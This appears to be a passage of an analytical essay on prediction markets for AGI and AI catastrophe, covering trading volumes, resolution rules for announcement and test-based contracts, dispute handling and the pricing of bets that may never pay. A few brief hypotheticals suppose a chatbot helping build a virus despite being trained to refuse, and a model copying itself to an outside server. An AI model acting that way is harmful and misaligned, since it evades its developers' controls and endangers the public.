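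The dates don't match other forecasts either. Less than half of the 78% falls before 2050, so these traders' median date for the disaster, if it happens, is after 2050. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, an undated overview, reports a median between 2035 and 2037 among Metaculus users who assumed that a catastrophe would happen. The questions may define the disaster differently, but there is little reason to look for a deeper explanation when the Manifold figures come from eight traders.

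Manifold's contract *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* had inconsistent prices in May 2026. Anthropic was at 55%, OpenAI at 48%, Google DeepMind at 35%, and ten other answers between 15% and 28%. Under the main rule, the organisation most responsible wins, so the prices should add up to about 100%, but they added up to 365%. A trader could buy a NO share in all thirteen answers for 9.35 mana and collect 12 if exactly one answer won, a profit of 28%. The contract would pay out only after human extinction, which may be why only nine people had traded.

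One Manifold user tried to write a contract on extinction that somebody could settle. In *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, the creator will poll experts in 2100 on what probability of an AI catastrophe people should have assigned in 2023. The market stood at 38% in September 2025, with 17 traders and 388 mana of volume. The first commenter asked what happens if the creator is dead by 2100.

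Other contracts are on disasters that most people would survive. The creator of Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* was working out how to treat a pandemic that began in an AI laboratory's work. The case for counting it would be stronger the more the AI's contribution explained how infectious and deadly the disease was, and weaker if human staff had simply blundered. One commenter wanted such markets to replace the "tired" ones on extinction. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* made a similar complaint, that extinction prices "trade more like opinion polls", and suggested using the pattern in other disasters, where the number of deaths roughly follows a power law. Each tenfold rise in the death toll then cuts the probability by the same factor. If a contract on 1,000 deaths cost 40 cents and one on 10,000 cost 20, the chance of 10 million deaths would be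 2.5%. Traders could be paid for being right about small disasters, and the curve would give an estimate for large ones, provided that AI disasters fit it.

For a time, Manifold ran a second version of selected markets in "sweepcash", a token that winners could withdraw as cash. These versions were running in March 2025, but it is unclear whether any of them covered an AI disaster.

### Beside model releases, politics and sport

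AI itself is a popular subject for betting. In late 2025, traders bet nearly $10 million on the latest OpenAI model, according to The Information. Polymarket's busiest AI contracts in August 2026 were on the release date of GPT-6 and on which company would have the best model at the end of the month. By 11 June, Struct showed $634,000 of trading on whether the Chinese company Alibaba would have the best model at the end of that month. That was eight times the volume of the AGI contract, even though the price of YES on Alibaba was close to zero.

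Markets on politics and sport are much larger. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) found $238 million in bets on whether Judy Shelton would be nominated to head the US central bank and $288 million on a US government shutdown. Fortune reported that Kalshi and Polymarket together took $5.7 billion in bets on the 2026 World Cup final. The table compares each dollar volume with the $78,000 in bets on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027. Ṁ stands for mana.

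| Contract | Price of YES | Volume | Multiple of $78,000 | Date of figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: OpenAI announces AGI by end of 2025 | 0.1¢ | $358,000 | 4.6 | December 2025 | Struct |
| Polymarket: OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | 12–13¢ | $78,000 | 1 | 11 June 2026 | Struct |
| Kalshi: OpenAI announces AGI before 2027, 2028, 2030 | 15¢, 26¢, 44¢ | – | – | 3 April 2026 | Solflare |
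| Kalshi: any company announces AGI before 2029, 2030, 2031 | 64¢, 71¢, 73¢ | – | – | undated | Solflare |
| Manifold: AGI before 2036 | about 50% | – | – | late 2025 | The Information |
| Manifold: rogue AI kills a million people before 2100 | 78% | Ṁ338 | – | February 2026 | Manifold |
| Manifold: Anthropic responsible, if AI wipes out humanity | 55% | Ṁ496 (all answers) | – | May 2026 | Manifold |
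| Manifold: risk of AI catastrophe, as judged in 2100 | 38% | Ṁ388 | – | September 2025 | Manifold |
| Polymarket: Anthropic's stock market valuation | 66% for $1.5–1.75 trillion | $319,000 (all answers) | 4.1 | 4 November 2026 | Polymarket |
| Polymarket: Anthropic has the best model at end of June 2026 | 85¢ | $1.82 million | 23 | 11 June 2026 | Struct |
| Latest OpenAI model | – | nearly $10 million | almost 130 | late 2025 | The Information |
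| Judy Shelton as nominee for central bank head | – | $238 million | about 3,050 | March 2026 | Asterisk |
| Kalshi and Polymarket: World Cup final | – | $5.7 billion | about 73,000 | 20 July 2026 | Fortune |

Most contracts trade far less than these, which are the most popular. Asterisk counted 2,821 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks such as wars, epidemics and bank failures, with $3.8 billion of volume. War and other geopolitical risks are the largest group. The average volume is about $1.35 million per contract, but the median is $82,000, because a few contracts account for most of the total. The median contract on a policy outcome had about $30,000 at the end of 2025, and the median on an economic indicator such as inflation had $13,000.

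By that standard, the contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 is ordinary, and the one for 2025 did better than most. The comparison makes them look slightly better than they are, since some of the war contracts settle within a day or a week and the AGI contract took more than seven months to reach $78,000. But AGI contracts don't seem more neglected than contracts on other serious questions. The comparison does not explain why AGI has not become one of the few subjects that attract millions of dollars, when the release of a new chatbot has.

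Public alarm does not seem to be enough to attract much trading. In 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Kalshi opened weekly contracts on case numbers and vaccinations, which averaged $8,000 each. The contracts had short deadlines and settled on clear numbers, and the danger was in the news every day. Asterisk found that several were badly mispriced. A contract on whether German cases would pass a set level in late December traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and then paid out.

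Some traders also bet on contracts with distant deadlines. Kalshi has a contract on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before August 2099. In April 2026, when the contract was about seven months old, roughly 116,000 shares had changed hands and 40,000 were outstanding, if the columns in *kalshi scraper*, a dataset of the exchange's contracts, mean what they appear to. At the YES price at the time, about 11 cents, 116,000 shares would cost roughly $13,000, which is a small sum, but traders may have to wait decades for the contract to resolve.

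## Deciding whether AGI has arrived

A contract on AGI has to specify an event that a resolver can check. Contracts have used company announcements, fixed tests, judges' verdicts and economic statistics. The events that are easiest to check tend to be the weakest evidence of what a machine can do.

### A company's announcement

Polymarket and Kalshi both settle their AGI contracts on announcements, but their wording differs. ClearMarket reproduces Polymarket's rules, and Solflare reproduces Kalshi's.

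| Contract | What counts as YES | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence" | OpenAI's official information, and "a consensus of credible reporting" |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI" | OpenAI |
| Kalshi, any company | A company "officially announces" that it has achieved AGI, in explicit terms | The company, US securities filings and 19 news organisations |

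Kalshi's any-company contract has the strictest rules. They exclude statements about "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" systems, and require that at least two of the listed news organisations have covered the company's finances or profile. This rules out a shell company registered to trigger the contract, but not a small start-up that wants publicity. Neither of the OpenAI contracts has similar exclusions. Polymarket's rules name OpenAI as the primary source and the press as the secondary one, but do not specify what happens if the two disagree. Partly for that reason, ClearMarket gives Polymarket's contract a C for clarity.

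None of the three contracts defines AGI. They are easy to resolve, because the resolver only has to read a statement from OpenAI, but OpenAI controls the outcome. It could announce that a mediocre model is AGI, or build an AGI and call it something else. Traders are therefore forecasting what OpenAI will announce, which its staff may know in advance.

Until recently, OpenAI also stood to save a large sum of money by declaring AGI, provided an expert panel agreed. OpenAI pays its investor Microsoft a share of its revenue, and under terms that OpenAI published in October 2025, the payments were to continue until the panel verified that AGI had arrived. In February 2026 the two companies said that their definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed.

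OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the arrangement two months later. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, the payments now run through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft (2026) gives the same terms, including a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Willison (2026), a programmer who has followed the clause's history, concluded that the AGI clause was dead. On the published terms, declaring AGI would not change these payments.

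This could have moved the price of the OpenAI contracts in either direction. OpenAI lost a financial reason to make the announcement, but an announcement also became less risky, because it would no longer start a formal process with billions of dollars at stake. The price was much the same in June 2026 as in late 2025. The two effects may have cancelled out, or the few traders may not have read the new terms.

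### A fixed test

If a test settles the bet, the company doesn't decide whether AGI has arrived. Kurzweil and Kapor wrote detailed rules for their bet on the Turing test. Each of three judges holds a two-hour typed conversation with each of four candidates, one machine and three people, for a total of 24 hours. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. A machine that nobody could tell from a person might still fail the ranking by chance.

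Shorter tests are much easier to pass. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had interrogators chat for five minutes with a machine and a person at the same time, then decide which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the interrogators picked it 73% of the time. The result was widely reported, but few people concluded that GPT-4.5 was AGI. A contract that said only "passes a Turing test" could have paid out on this result and surprised many holders on both sides.

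The longer test may never take place. Someone has to recruit the judges and the human candidates, and find a laboratory willing to enter a model. The laboratory would also have to train or instruct its model to seem slower and less knowledgeable than it is, because a system that answers hard questions in six languages within seconds would be recognized as a machine. AI companies generally train their products to admit to being machines, and have little reason to do this work for a $20,000 bet. Kapor bet that no computer would pass in time, so on a literal reading he wins if nobody holds the test.

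Metaculus tried to avoid relying on a single test. Its early question on "weakly general" AI required one system to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
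- beat 75% of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The system also had to be unified enough to discuss its own work, for example by explaining how it solved an SAT problem. This requirement was meant to exclude four separate programs presented as one system.

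Some of these requirements are now hard to check. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had reached about the 89th percentile in SAT mathematics, but companies train such models on huge amounts of web text, and an outsider can't confirm that it contains fewer than ten SAT papers. The Loebner Prize has not run since 2019, so a resolver would have to judge what would have won it. Specialised programs have thoroughly explored *Montezuma's Revenge*, a famous problem for game-playing programs in the 2010s, but a company selling a general assistant gains little by testing it on the game. Since all the conditions must hold at once, a single untested one can keep the question open for years, so forecasters must also estimate whether anyone will run the test.

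Manifold's best-known AGI contract is more flexible. Traders bet on when an AI will pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test, in which judges who know the weaknesses of AI systems try to expose the machine. The rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet serve as a model, but other tests of similar quality would also count. The contract could therefore still be settled if the Kurzweil–Kapor test never happens, but somebody would have to decide whether a different test was good enough, and traders can't know in advance how strict that person will be.

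Even a precise numerical test leaves room for argument. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments in which an AI agent must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard procedure of ARC Prize, which runs the test. That procedure discards the model's reasoning after each move. With a setup that let it keep its reasoning, the model scored 99.9% and needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels.

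Suppose a contract paid out if any model scored 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. A YES holder could argue that a fair test lets the model remember its last move, as people do. A NO holder could reply that ARC Prize uses its standard procedure to compare models from different companies. Both scores are genuine, so if the contract didn't name a procedure, the resolver would have to choose between them. Few contract writers would have thought to name one a year earlier.

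### Judges and panels

The remaining way to settle what AGI means is to ask a panel of experts. A panel can ignore publicity stunts and consider abilities that nobody had thought to test when trading opened. But traders then have to predict the panel's opinion, and the choice of members may decide the outcome, because AI company founders and cognitive scientists could vote in opposite ways on the same model.

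Microsoft and OpenAI's expert panel was the most consequential body of this kind anyone had planned, since its verdict would have ended the revenue payments. The plan lasted about six months before the companies replaced that trigger with a fixed end date. They may have had other reasons for revising the deal, but even with a strong incentive to define AGI carefully and the money to hire experts, they ended up with a date and a cap. A contract with a few thousand dollars at stake can't pay for a comparable panel. Hanson's lottery for judging fees was meant to solve that problem, but none of the AGI contracts on today's exchanges seems to use it.

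Manifold usually lets the user who wrote the question decide the outcome. This works well if the creator is conscientious, still active on the site and not trading heavily in the contract. Creators can also clarify the wording as cases come up, which helps confused traders but can hurt those who bought on a different reading. An AI program judges the AI singularity questions. It is likely to remain available, but traders may reasonably question whether a language model can judge neutrally whether language models have become generally intelligent.

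### An economic measure

An economic contract, such as Hanson's claim that world product would double in five years, can be resolved without defining intelligence. But a contract on a single year of very fast growth could pay out because the economy was recovering from a deep slump, even if AI contributed nothing. The world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020 and grew by about 6% in 2021, mostly because businesses reopened after the pandemic. Five years of fast growth are harder to attribute to a recovery, but traders have to wait five years, and then for statisticians to publish and revise their figures.

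A contract based on economic growth can also miss AGI. Regulation, a shortage of chips or caution among employers could keep growth at ordinary rates long after a machine could do most jobs. And if AI makes many services nearly free, measured output may understate how much people's lives have changed.

Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would give a faster signal. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' view that explosive growth from AI ought to show up there first if investors expected it. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and companies that expect a boom want to borrow, so lenders can charge more. A contract could pay if the yield on a long-dated, inflation-protected government bond passed some level, which anyone could check on any trading day. But government borrowing or a change in central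 bank policy can also raise that yield, so traders would mostly be betting on interest rates rather than on AGI.

### Deaths and their causes

Contracts on catastrophe need a threshold, usually a number of deaths, such as the one million or ten million in Manifold's contracts. Deaths from a large disaster can be hard to count. For 2020 and 2021, countries reported about 5.4 million deaths from COVID-19. In 2022, months after that period ended, the World Health Organization published a better estimate of 14.9 million, based on how many more people had died than in normal years. A contract on ten million deaths would have settled NO on the first figure and YES on the second.

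Manifold's rogue-AI contracts count deaths over 365 days. A time limit lets the resolver stop counting at a fixed point and excludes deaths only remotely connected to the event, but it also excludes slow disasters. If a rogue system disrupted food supplies and 400,000 people died in each of the next three years, the total would be 1.2 million, but no 365-day period would reach a million.

The cause of a catastrophe is harder to establish than the death toll. Suppose a small group releases an engineered virus that kills two million people, and investigators find that its members had spent months consulting a chatbot. A contract about rogue AI would most naturally resolve NO, because people chose to kill and the chatbot did what they asked. But if the company had trained the chatbot to refuse such requests and it helped anyway, a YES holder could argue that it had escaped the company's control.

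A broader contract on "AI disasters" avoids that argument but raises another, over how much the AI contributed. The group might have made a virus without the chatbot, perhaps more slowly or in a less infectious form, and a resolver would have to estimate how many people that virus would have killed. The best evidence would be the chat records and the group's laboratory notes, most of which the AI company and the police would hold. The company would have reason to keep them secret for fear of lawsuits, and the police to avoid publishing a recipe. Such questions can also take years to settle. Investigators were still arguing about where COVID-19 came from more than five years after it appeared.

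Manifold partly solves this problem by letting a contract's creator resolve it to a percentage. If the AI seemed about half responsible, a YES share could pay half. The resolver would not have to choose between two bad answers, but traders would still have to guess the percentage.

### Who settles a dispute

Kalshi decides the outcomes of its own contracts. Each contract names a source agency, and the value that agency documents at expiry determines the payout. Kalshi's standard terms move the expiry forward if the event happens early, and call for settlement by the day after expiry. Before settlement, Kalshi may "at its sole discretion" begin a review of the outcome. Traders can complain, but Kalshi's staff decide whether a review is warranted. OpenAI is the only listed source for the OpenAI contract, so if the company makes a vague statement, the staff have to interpret it.

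Polymarket leaves the final decision to holders of UMA's token, who vote if traders object to two successive proposals. Votes are weighted by the number of tokens each voter has staked. Voters who side with the majority earn a reward, and the others lose a small part of their stake. This is meant to make honest voting profitable, assuming most voters will converge on the truth. When the truth is unclear, though, a voter earns most by guessing what the other voters will choose. Token holders may also have money in the contract they are voting on.

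A 2025 dispute shows how this works when the test is a consensus of credible reporting, the wording that Polymarket also uses for AGI. Traders had bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He appeared at a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news organisations called a suit. The token holders voted NO, and traders who had counted press reports in favour of YES lost their money. Voters could surely also disagree with reporters about whether AGI has arrived, which is harder to judge than whether a man is wearing a suit.

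Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* takes the more favourable view that the exchanges have handled their disputed outcomes about as well as they could have. That may be right, but a trader can still lose money because of an exchange's reasonable decision if she could not have predicted it.

The bonds also give some traders a reason to propose outcomes they may not believe. A trader who holds 5,000 YES shares in the OpenAI contract at 12 cents would gain $4,400 in share value if she proposed YES and won, but would forfeit only a $750 bond if she lost. She would profit on average from any proposal with more than about a 15% chance of success, even if she didn't believe that OpenAI had announced anything. This may be why the contract accepts proposals only from approved accounts.

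### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came closer than the company ever had to making an announcement that would settle these contracts.

Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He said of the moment when AGI arrived, "I think it might be about this model." The Israeli news site ynet, in *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*, reported that he gave the same personal view when a reporter asked him directly whether OpenAI had reached AGI. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account from The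 New Stack quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

Business Standard pointed out that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reported that days earlier Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term". ARC Prize said that Astra's result was not proof of AGI, because the test environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world. That is a sensible point about the model, but ARC Prize's opinion has no bearing on any of the three announcement contracts.

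YES holders had a real case under Polymarket's wording. Brockman is an official representative of OpenAI, and he directly answered a direct question at an official briefing. Some of the press took his answer as an announcement. Constantin (2026) ran under the headline *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, and Hindustan Times wrote that OpenAI "claims GPT-6 Astra marks the arrival" of AGI. NO holders could point out that Brockman gave a personal opinion, avoided the question about a formal declaration and left the verdict to users. Other coverage, including Business Standard's, supported that reading. NO seems the better answer, because a company that tells its customers to decide for themselves has not announced that it created an AGI. But the rules don't define "announces", so YES was arguable.

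Kalshi's contracts leave less doubt. The one on OpenAI accepts evidence only from OpenAI, and the company's written materials did not contain the claim, although a YES holder could argue that a briefing by its president also counts as evidence from OpenAI. The any-company contract requires an official announcement explicitly stating that the company has achieved AGI. "Welcome to the AGI era" does not explicitly state that, and a president's personal view is hard to call official.

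The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported a post Huang made three days after the launch. The post didn't satisfy any of the contracts' wordings, because Huang can't speak for OpenAI and wasn't claiming that Nvidia had built AGI. His remark in March that "we've achieved AGI" is harder to judge under the any-company contract, since "we" could mean Nvidia, the industry or humanity. But the contract requires a company to make an official announcement about itself, which probably excludes that remark too.

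The Polymarket contract was apparently still open four days after the launch. It is unclear how far the price moved after the briefing, and there is no known formal dispute over Brockman's words. A trader who bought YES in June because they were sure Astra was AGI would still have been waiting for OpenAI to say so in words that satisfied the contract.

### What ambiguity costs a trader

Vague wording does harm mainly because traders don't know how often a resolver would rule each way, so a careful trader will assume the worst about whichever side she is thinking of buying. If traders knew these odds, any value that ambiguity took from one side would go to the other.

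Suppose that before the launch a trader thought there was an 8% chance of a clear announcement from OpenAI by the end of the year, a 20% chance of something as vague as Brockman's remarks, and a 72% chance of neither. In the vague case, she thought the chance of a YES ruling was between 10% and 50%. A YES share would have been worth between 10 and 18 cents to her, and a NO share between 82 and 90.

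If she is cautious, she will pay at most 10 cents for YES and 82 for NO. YES sells for 12 or 13 cents and NO for 88, so she buys neither. Her limits add up to 92 cents, 8 cents less than the dollar that one share of each is certain to pay. Traders who follow UMA's votes closely may have a narrower range of estimates and be glad to trade with her, which gives her another reason to stay out.

If the rules excluded personal opinions and required a written statement from the company, the vague cases would all settle as NO. Her beliefs about OpenAI would be the same, but a NO share would be worth 92 cents to her, and she would buy it at 88.

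## Why a bet on catastrophe may never pay

Traders who bet on a catastrophe may gain nothing even if it happens and the market resolves correctly, because the exchange may have collapsed, money may have lost its value or nobody may be left alive. Traders can foresee this, so the price of a YES share depends on both how likely they think the catastrophe is and what they expect a dollar to be worth afterwards.

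### The most a trader should pay

Suppose a trader puts the chance of a catastrophe at *p*. If it happens and her YES share wins, *s* is the chance that she receives the dollar she is owed. A dollar after the catastrophe is worth *m* times as much to her as a dollar in a world without one, so if *m* is 0.1, it is worth only what ten cents would have been otherwise.

She can buy a share for *q* dollars or keep the money until the deadline. Money she keeps is worth *m* per dollar if the catastrophe happens and 1 per dollar if it doesn't, so on average it is worth *q* × (*p·m* + 1 − *p*). The share is worth something only if the catastrophe happens and she gets paid, so its average value is *p·m·s*. The two are equal at

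*q* = *p·m·s* / (*p·m* + 1 − *p*)

and she should pay no more than that. By the same reasoning, the most she should pay for a NO share is (1 − *p*) / (*p·m* + 1 − *p*), assuming that the exchange always pays if there is no catastrophe. In every row of this table, she thinks the catastrophe has a 20% chance.

| What she expects afterwards | *m* | *s* | Most she should pay for YES | Most she should pay for NO |
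|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money and the exchange work as before | 1 | 1 | 20¢ | 80¢ |
| The exchange has an even chance of failing | 1 | 0.5 | 10¢ | 80¢ |
| She is poor, and each dollar matters three times as much | 3 | 1 | 43¢ | 57¢ |
| Money has lost nine-tenths of its use | 0.1 | 1 | 2.4¢ | 97.6¢ |
| Everyone is dead | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |

The share in the third row works like house insurance. People pay more for insurance than its average payout because they would need the money badly after a fire. Prices may therefore be higher than how likely traders think a moderate disaster is, and lower than how likely they think a severe one is.

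An outsider who sees only the price can't tell which row applies, and a low price can occur even when traders think catastrophe is likely. Solving the formula for *p* gives *q* / (*q* + *m*(*s* − *q*)). If a trader will pay at most 5 cents, she believes the chance is 5% if *m* and *s* are both 1, but 34% if *m* is 0.1 and *s* is still 1. If she also doubts that the exchange will survive and puts *s* at 0.5, with *m* still at 0.1, she believes the chance is 53%.

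Betting NO is safer. If everyone dies, a NO holder loses his stake, but he could not have spent it anyway. Someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely should still value a NO share at a dollar and buy it at 95 cents, since he gains 5 cents in every future where he can use them. He might reasonably prefer to spend the 95 cents now, but that is a reason to stay out of the market, not to buy YES. A person who expects extinction could benefit only from money paid to him before the catastrophe.

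### If AGI goes well

Money may also change in value if AGI arrives and harms nobody. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Joshua Fox lists both extreme utopia and extinction as conditions that make a bet hard to settle, because the payment currency may be "missing or altered beyond recognition". If machines make nearly everything cheap, an extra dollar matters little, and *m* is below 1. If wages collapse and people live on what they already own, an extra dollar could matter far more than it does now.

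Suppose a trader puts the chance of such an AGI at 50%. If *m* is 0.2, she should pay at most 17 cents for YES, so anyone who reads her price as a probability will think she is much more sceptical than she is. If *m* is 3, she should pay up to 75 cents, and her price will overstate her estimate. The growth coupons at the Foresight Institute had this second problem, because traders staked units of a fund that would be worth most in a boom. Two people who agree that the chance is 50% but disagree about *m* could trade with each other at 40 cents, and an outsider would learn nothing about AGI from their trade.

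This matters less for the announcement contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi, which would settle soon after a company made its statement, when a dollar would presumably still buy about as much as before. It matters most for a contract on transformative AI, which pays only once the economy has changed.

A bet between Fox and Hanson avoids the problem by paying out only after AGI has arrived. Hanson wins if the AGI that first controls more computing power than ordinary humans derives from emulations of human brains, and Fox wins if it doesn't. The loser owes the value, at payout, of $3,000 invested in a stock index fund when the bet was made. AGI exists in both outcomes, so if money is worth about the same in each, *m* cancels out of the formula and the odds reflect the two men's beliefs about what sort of AGI will come first. The bet gives no information about when AGI will arrive or whether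 it will be dangerous.

### Extinction prices on Manifold

According to the formula, a YES share on extinction is worth nothing and a NO share is worth a dollar, but prices on Manifold don't follow it. In the Manifold market *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human*, traders bet on whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, given various earlier events, and prices range from 4% to 66%.

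These traders are unlikely to be buying YES for the payout. A commenter under *AI Doom Markets* calls such contracts "mana-weighted polls". Another, under *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS*, doubts that a contract on AI wiping out humanity before 2030 can show even the traders' average belief, since YES buyers can't profit whether or not it happens. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* expects traders to lean towards NO for the same reason. Yet Scrooge McDuck points out that NO holders can earn better annual returns elsewhere on the site, so few of them bother to push the price down to zero. This makes the market a poor poll, which gives more weight to people who have more mana and are willing to leave it invested.

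The conditional contract has only two traders, so it may hardly count as a poll. Its prices imply a 13% risk of catastrophe if deep learning revenue doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030, and 5% if it doesn't. They also imply a 45% risk if an AI system is shut down for seeking power before 2050, and 13% if none is. The overall risk has to lie between the two figures in each pair, so it can only be 13%. But that would require certainty that revenue will keep doubling and that no AI will be shut down for seeking power before 2050, which the two traders surely don't believe.

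Resale gives YES shares some value. A trader who buys at 5% can sell at 10% if alarming news or an influx of worried users drives up the price, and her profit doesn't depend on whether a catastrophe happens. One Manifold commenter defended the site's unresolvable contracts on these grounds, arguing that traders still gain or lose as events change other traders' minds. That is true as long as later buyers respond to evidence. But each buyer who hopes to profit from resale needs another buyer after her, so she has to forecast other traders' opinions about AI as well as AI itself.

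The creator of Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060, what will have contributed to* tried to avoid locking up traders' mana until then. Traders bet for about a week on explanations for humanity's survival, such as worldwide coordination to slow down AI or the failure to build a superintelligence at all. The creator then resolved every answer N/A, which reversed the trades and returned the mana. If humanity is still around in 2060, a moderator is supposed to undo that resolution, restore traders' positions and have experts grade each answer from 0 to 100%.

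The contract attracted 56 traders and about 12,000 mana in trading volume. One trader complained that bad opinions carried no consequences. Another thought experts would struggle to say which factor had saved the world unless humanity had only narrowly escaped. The creator called it a "weird experiment" and wasn't sure it had produced much insight. The contract also leaves out the chance of doom, since every answer assumes that people survived.

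### Disasters with survivors

The simplest fix is to set the death threshold low enough that winners could survive to collect. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* would pay out if AI killed about 400 million people within three months. Seven people had traded it, and its price implied a 5% probability.

A commenter there, apparently Eliezer Yudkowsky, objected that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. Traders would then be pricing only the unlikely case in which half a billion people die and Manifold still pays out. A trader might see a 20% chance of passing the threshold and think nine in ten of those cases end in extinction. A dollar is worth nothing in those nine, and if it keeps its usual value in the tenth, *m* averages 0.1. She should then pay at most 2.4 cents for a contract that pays a dollar, so the lower threshold doesn't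 help her much.

Another user asked why an AI should go suddenly from killing nobody to killing everybody, which Scrooge McDuck also finds hard to believe. Among other kinds of disasters, small ones are common and huge ones are rare. He thinks this pattern outweighs the arguments that AI might cause a few car deaths and some thefts and then, within a few years, kill 8 billion people at once. Contracts on small disasters are good evidence about large ones if he is right, but very weak evidence if Yudkowsky is. In Yudkowsky's scenario, people who fear AI most can also expect to make almost nothing from those contracts.

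The existing prices don't settle the disagreement. Traders in a Manifold contract gave a 3% chance that a rogue AI would kill a million people before 2030, while traders in another contract gave a 5% chance of 400 million deaths. The rogue-AI contract has narrower criteria, and the prices may come from different months, but each contract had only seven or eight traders, so it's possible that nobody compared them.

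### Near misses

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that the missing payout matters less than the lack of discipline for traders who underestimate the risk. People who overestimate the chance of a catastrophe lose a little money every year, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the catastrophe happens. Suppose the true chance is 1% a year, and a trader who believes it is 0.1% sells YES shares cheaply for 50 years. He has a 60% chance of never having to pay, in which case he would retire with a profit and a reputation for good judgment.

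Armstrong suggests betting on near misses instead, such as a large meteor that passes between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving a nuclear power, or an accident in a biotechnology laboratory. These events recur, and bettors can still collect their winnings afterward. If a near miss happens about once every five years, the complacent trader will see about ten over 50 years, and will either change his mind or run out of money.

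The price gives the rate of near misses, which is useful only to someone who knows how many near misses there are for each catastrophe. For meteors, that ratio can be calculated from geometry. The Earth's disc has about 1/3,600 the area of the disc inside the Moon's orbit, so roughly one in 3,600 meteors that cross the larger disc will hit the Earth, or somewhat more because of the Earth's gravity.

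For AI, nobody knows the ratio of incidents to disasters. If engineers catch a model copying itself to an outside server, that might be one of ten incidents before a disaster or one of ten thousand. The ratio could also change, because a frightening incident may lead companies to take more care. A rise in reported incidents might even mean that monitoring has improved and the danger has fallen. The company that runs the model is often the first to learn of an incident and may prefer not to publish it.

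### Betting on what forecasters will say

Traders can also bet on later opinions about the risk of a catastrophe, and these bets can settle without one happening. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* will settle YES if the median respondent to the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI puts that probability above 5%. In May 2026 it stood at 69%, with 49 traders. The median in the 2022 survey was 5%, and many people answer such questions with a round 5 or 10. The median could therefore stay at 5%, and the market settle NO, even if a large minority of experts had become much more worried.

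Bets on opinions in the distant future have a different weakness, because only survivors can be asked. One Manifold user plans to poll experts, possibly including superintelligences, in 2100. Since humanity, or successors it chose, will have survived, those experts may conclude that the danger was never great. Traders who expect this have a reason to bet on a lower estimate of the danger than their own.

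A chain of one-year contracts, each paying the opening price of the next, could shorten the wait. But if next year's contract will also open too low, a trader who bids this year's price up to the correct level loses money. She would have to hold a position through the whole chain to profit from being right.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that needs no outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and the operator pays the others according to how far they moved the forecast towards the final one. If the previous forecast was *a*, a forecaster says *b*, and the final forecast is *r*, she receives

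*r* ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*))

multiplied by some sum of money. With $100 as the multiplier, someone who moves the forecast from 10% to 20% earns $8.50 if it ends at 25%, and loses $3.67 if it ends back at 10%. If everybody repeats the same number, nobody earns anything from the score.

In a self-resolving market, the last forecaster has seen everyone else's contribution, so their forecast stands in for the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasts are then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes that everyone is perfectly rational and starts from the same prior, the probability a person assigns before seeing any evidence. People who argue about AI catastrophe don't share a prior. *The Extinction Tournament* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, domain experts gave a 3% chance of extinction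 from AI by 2100, while superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave 0.4%. Months of discussion and prizes for persuasive arguments did not bring the groups together. A worried forecaster who expected the last forecaster to be a superforecaster would therefore have an incentive to give a low number.

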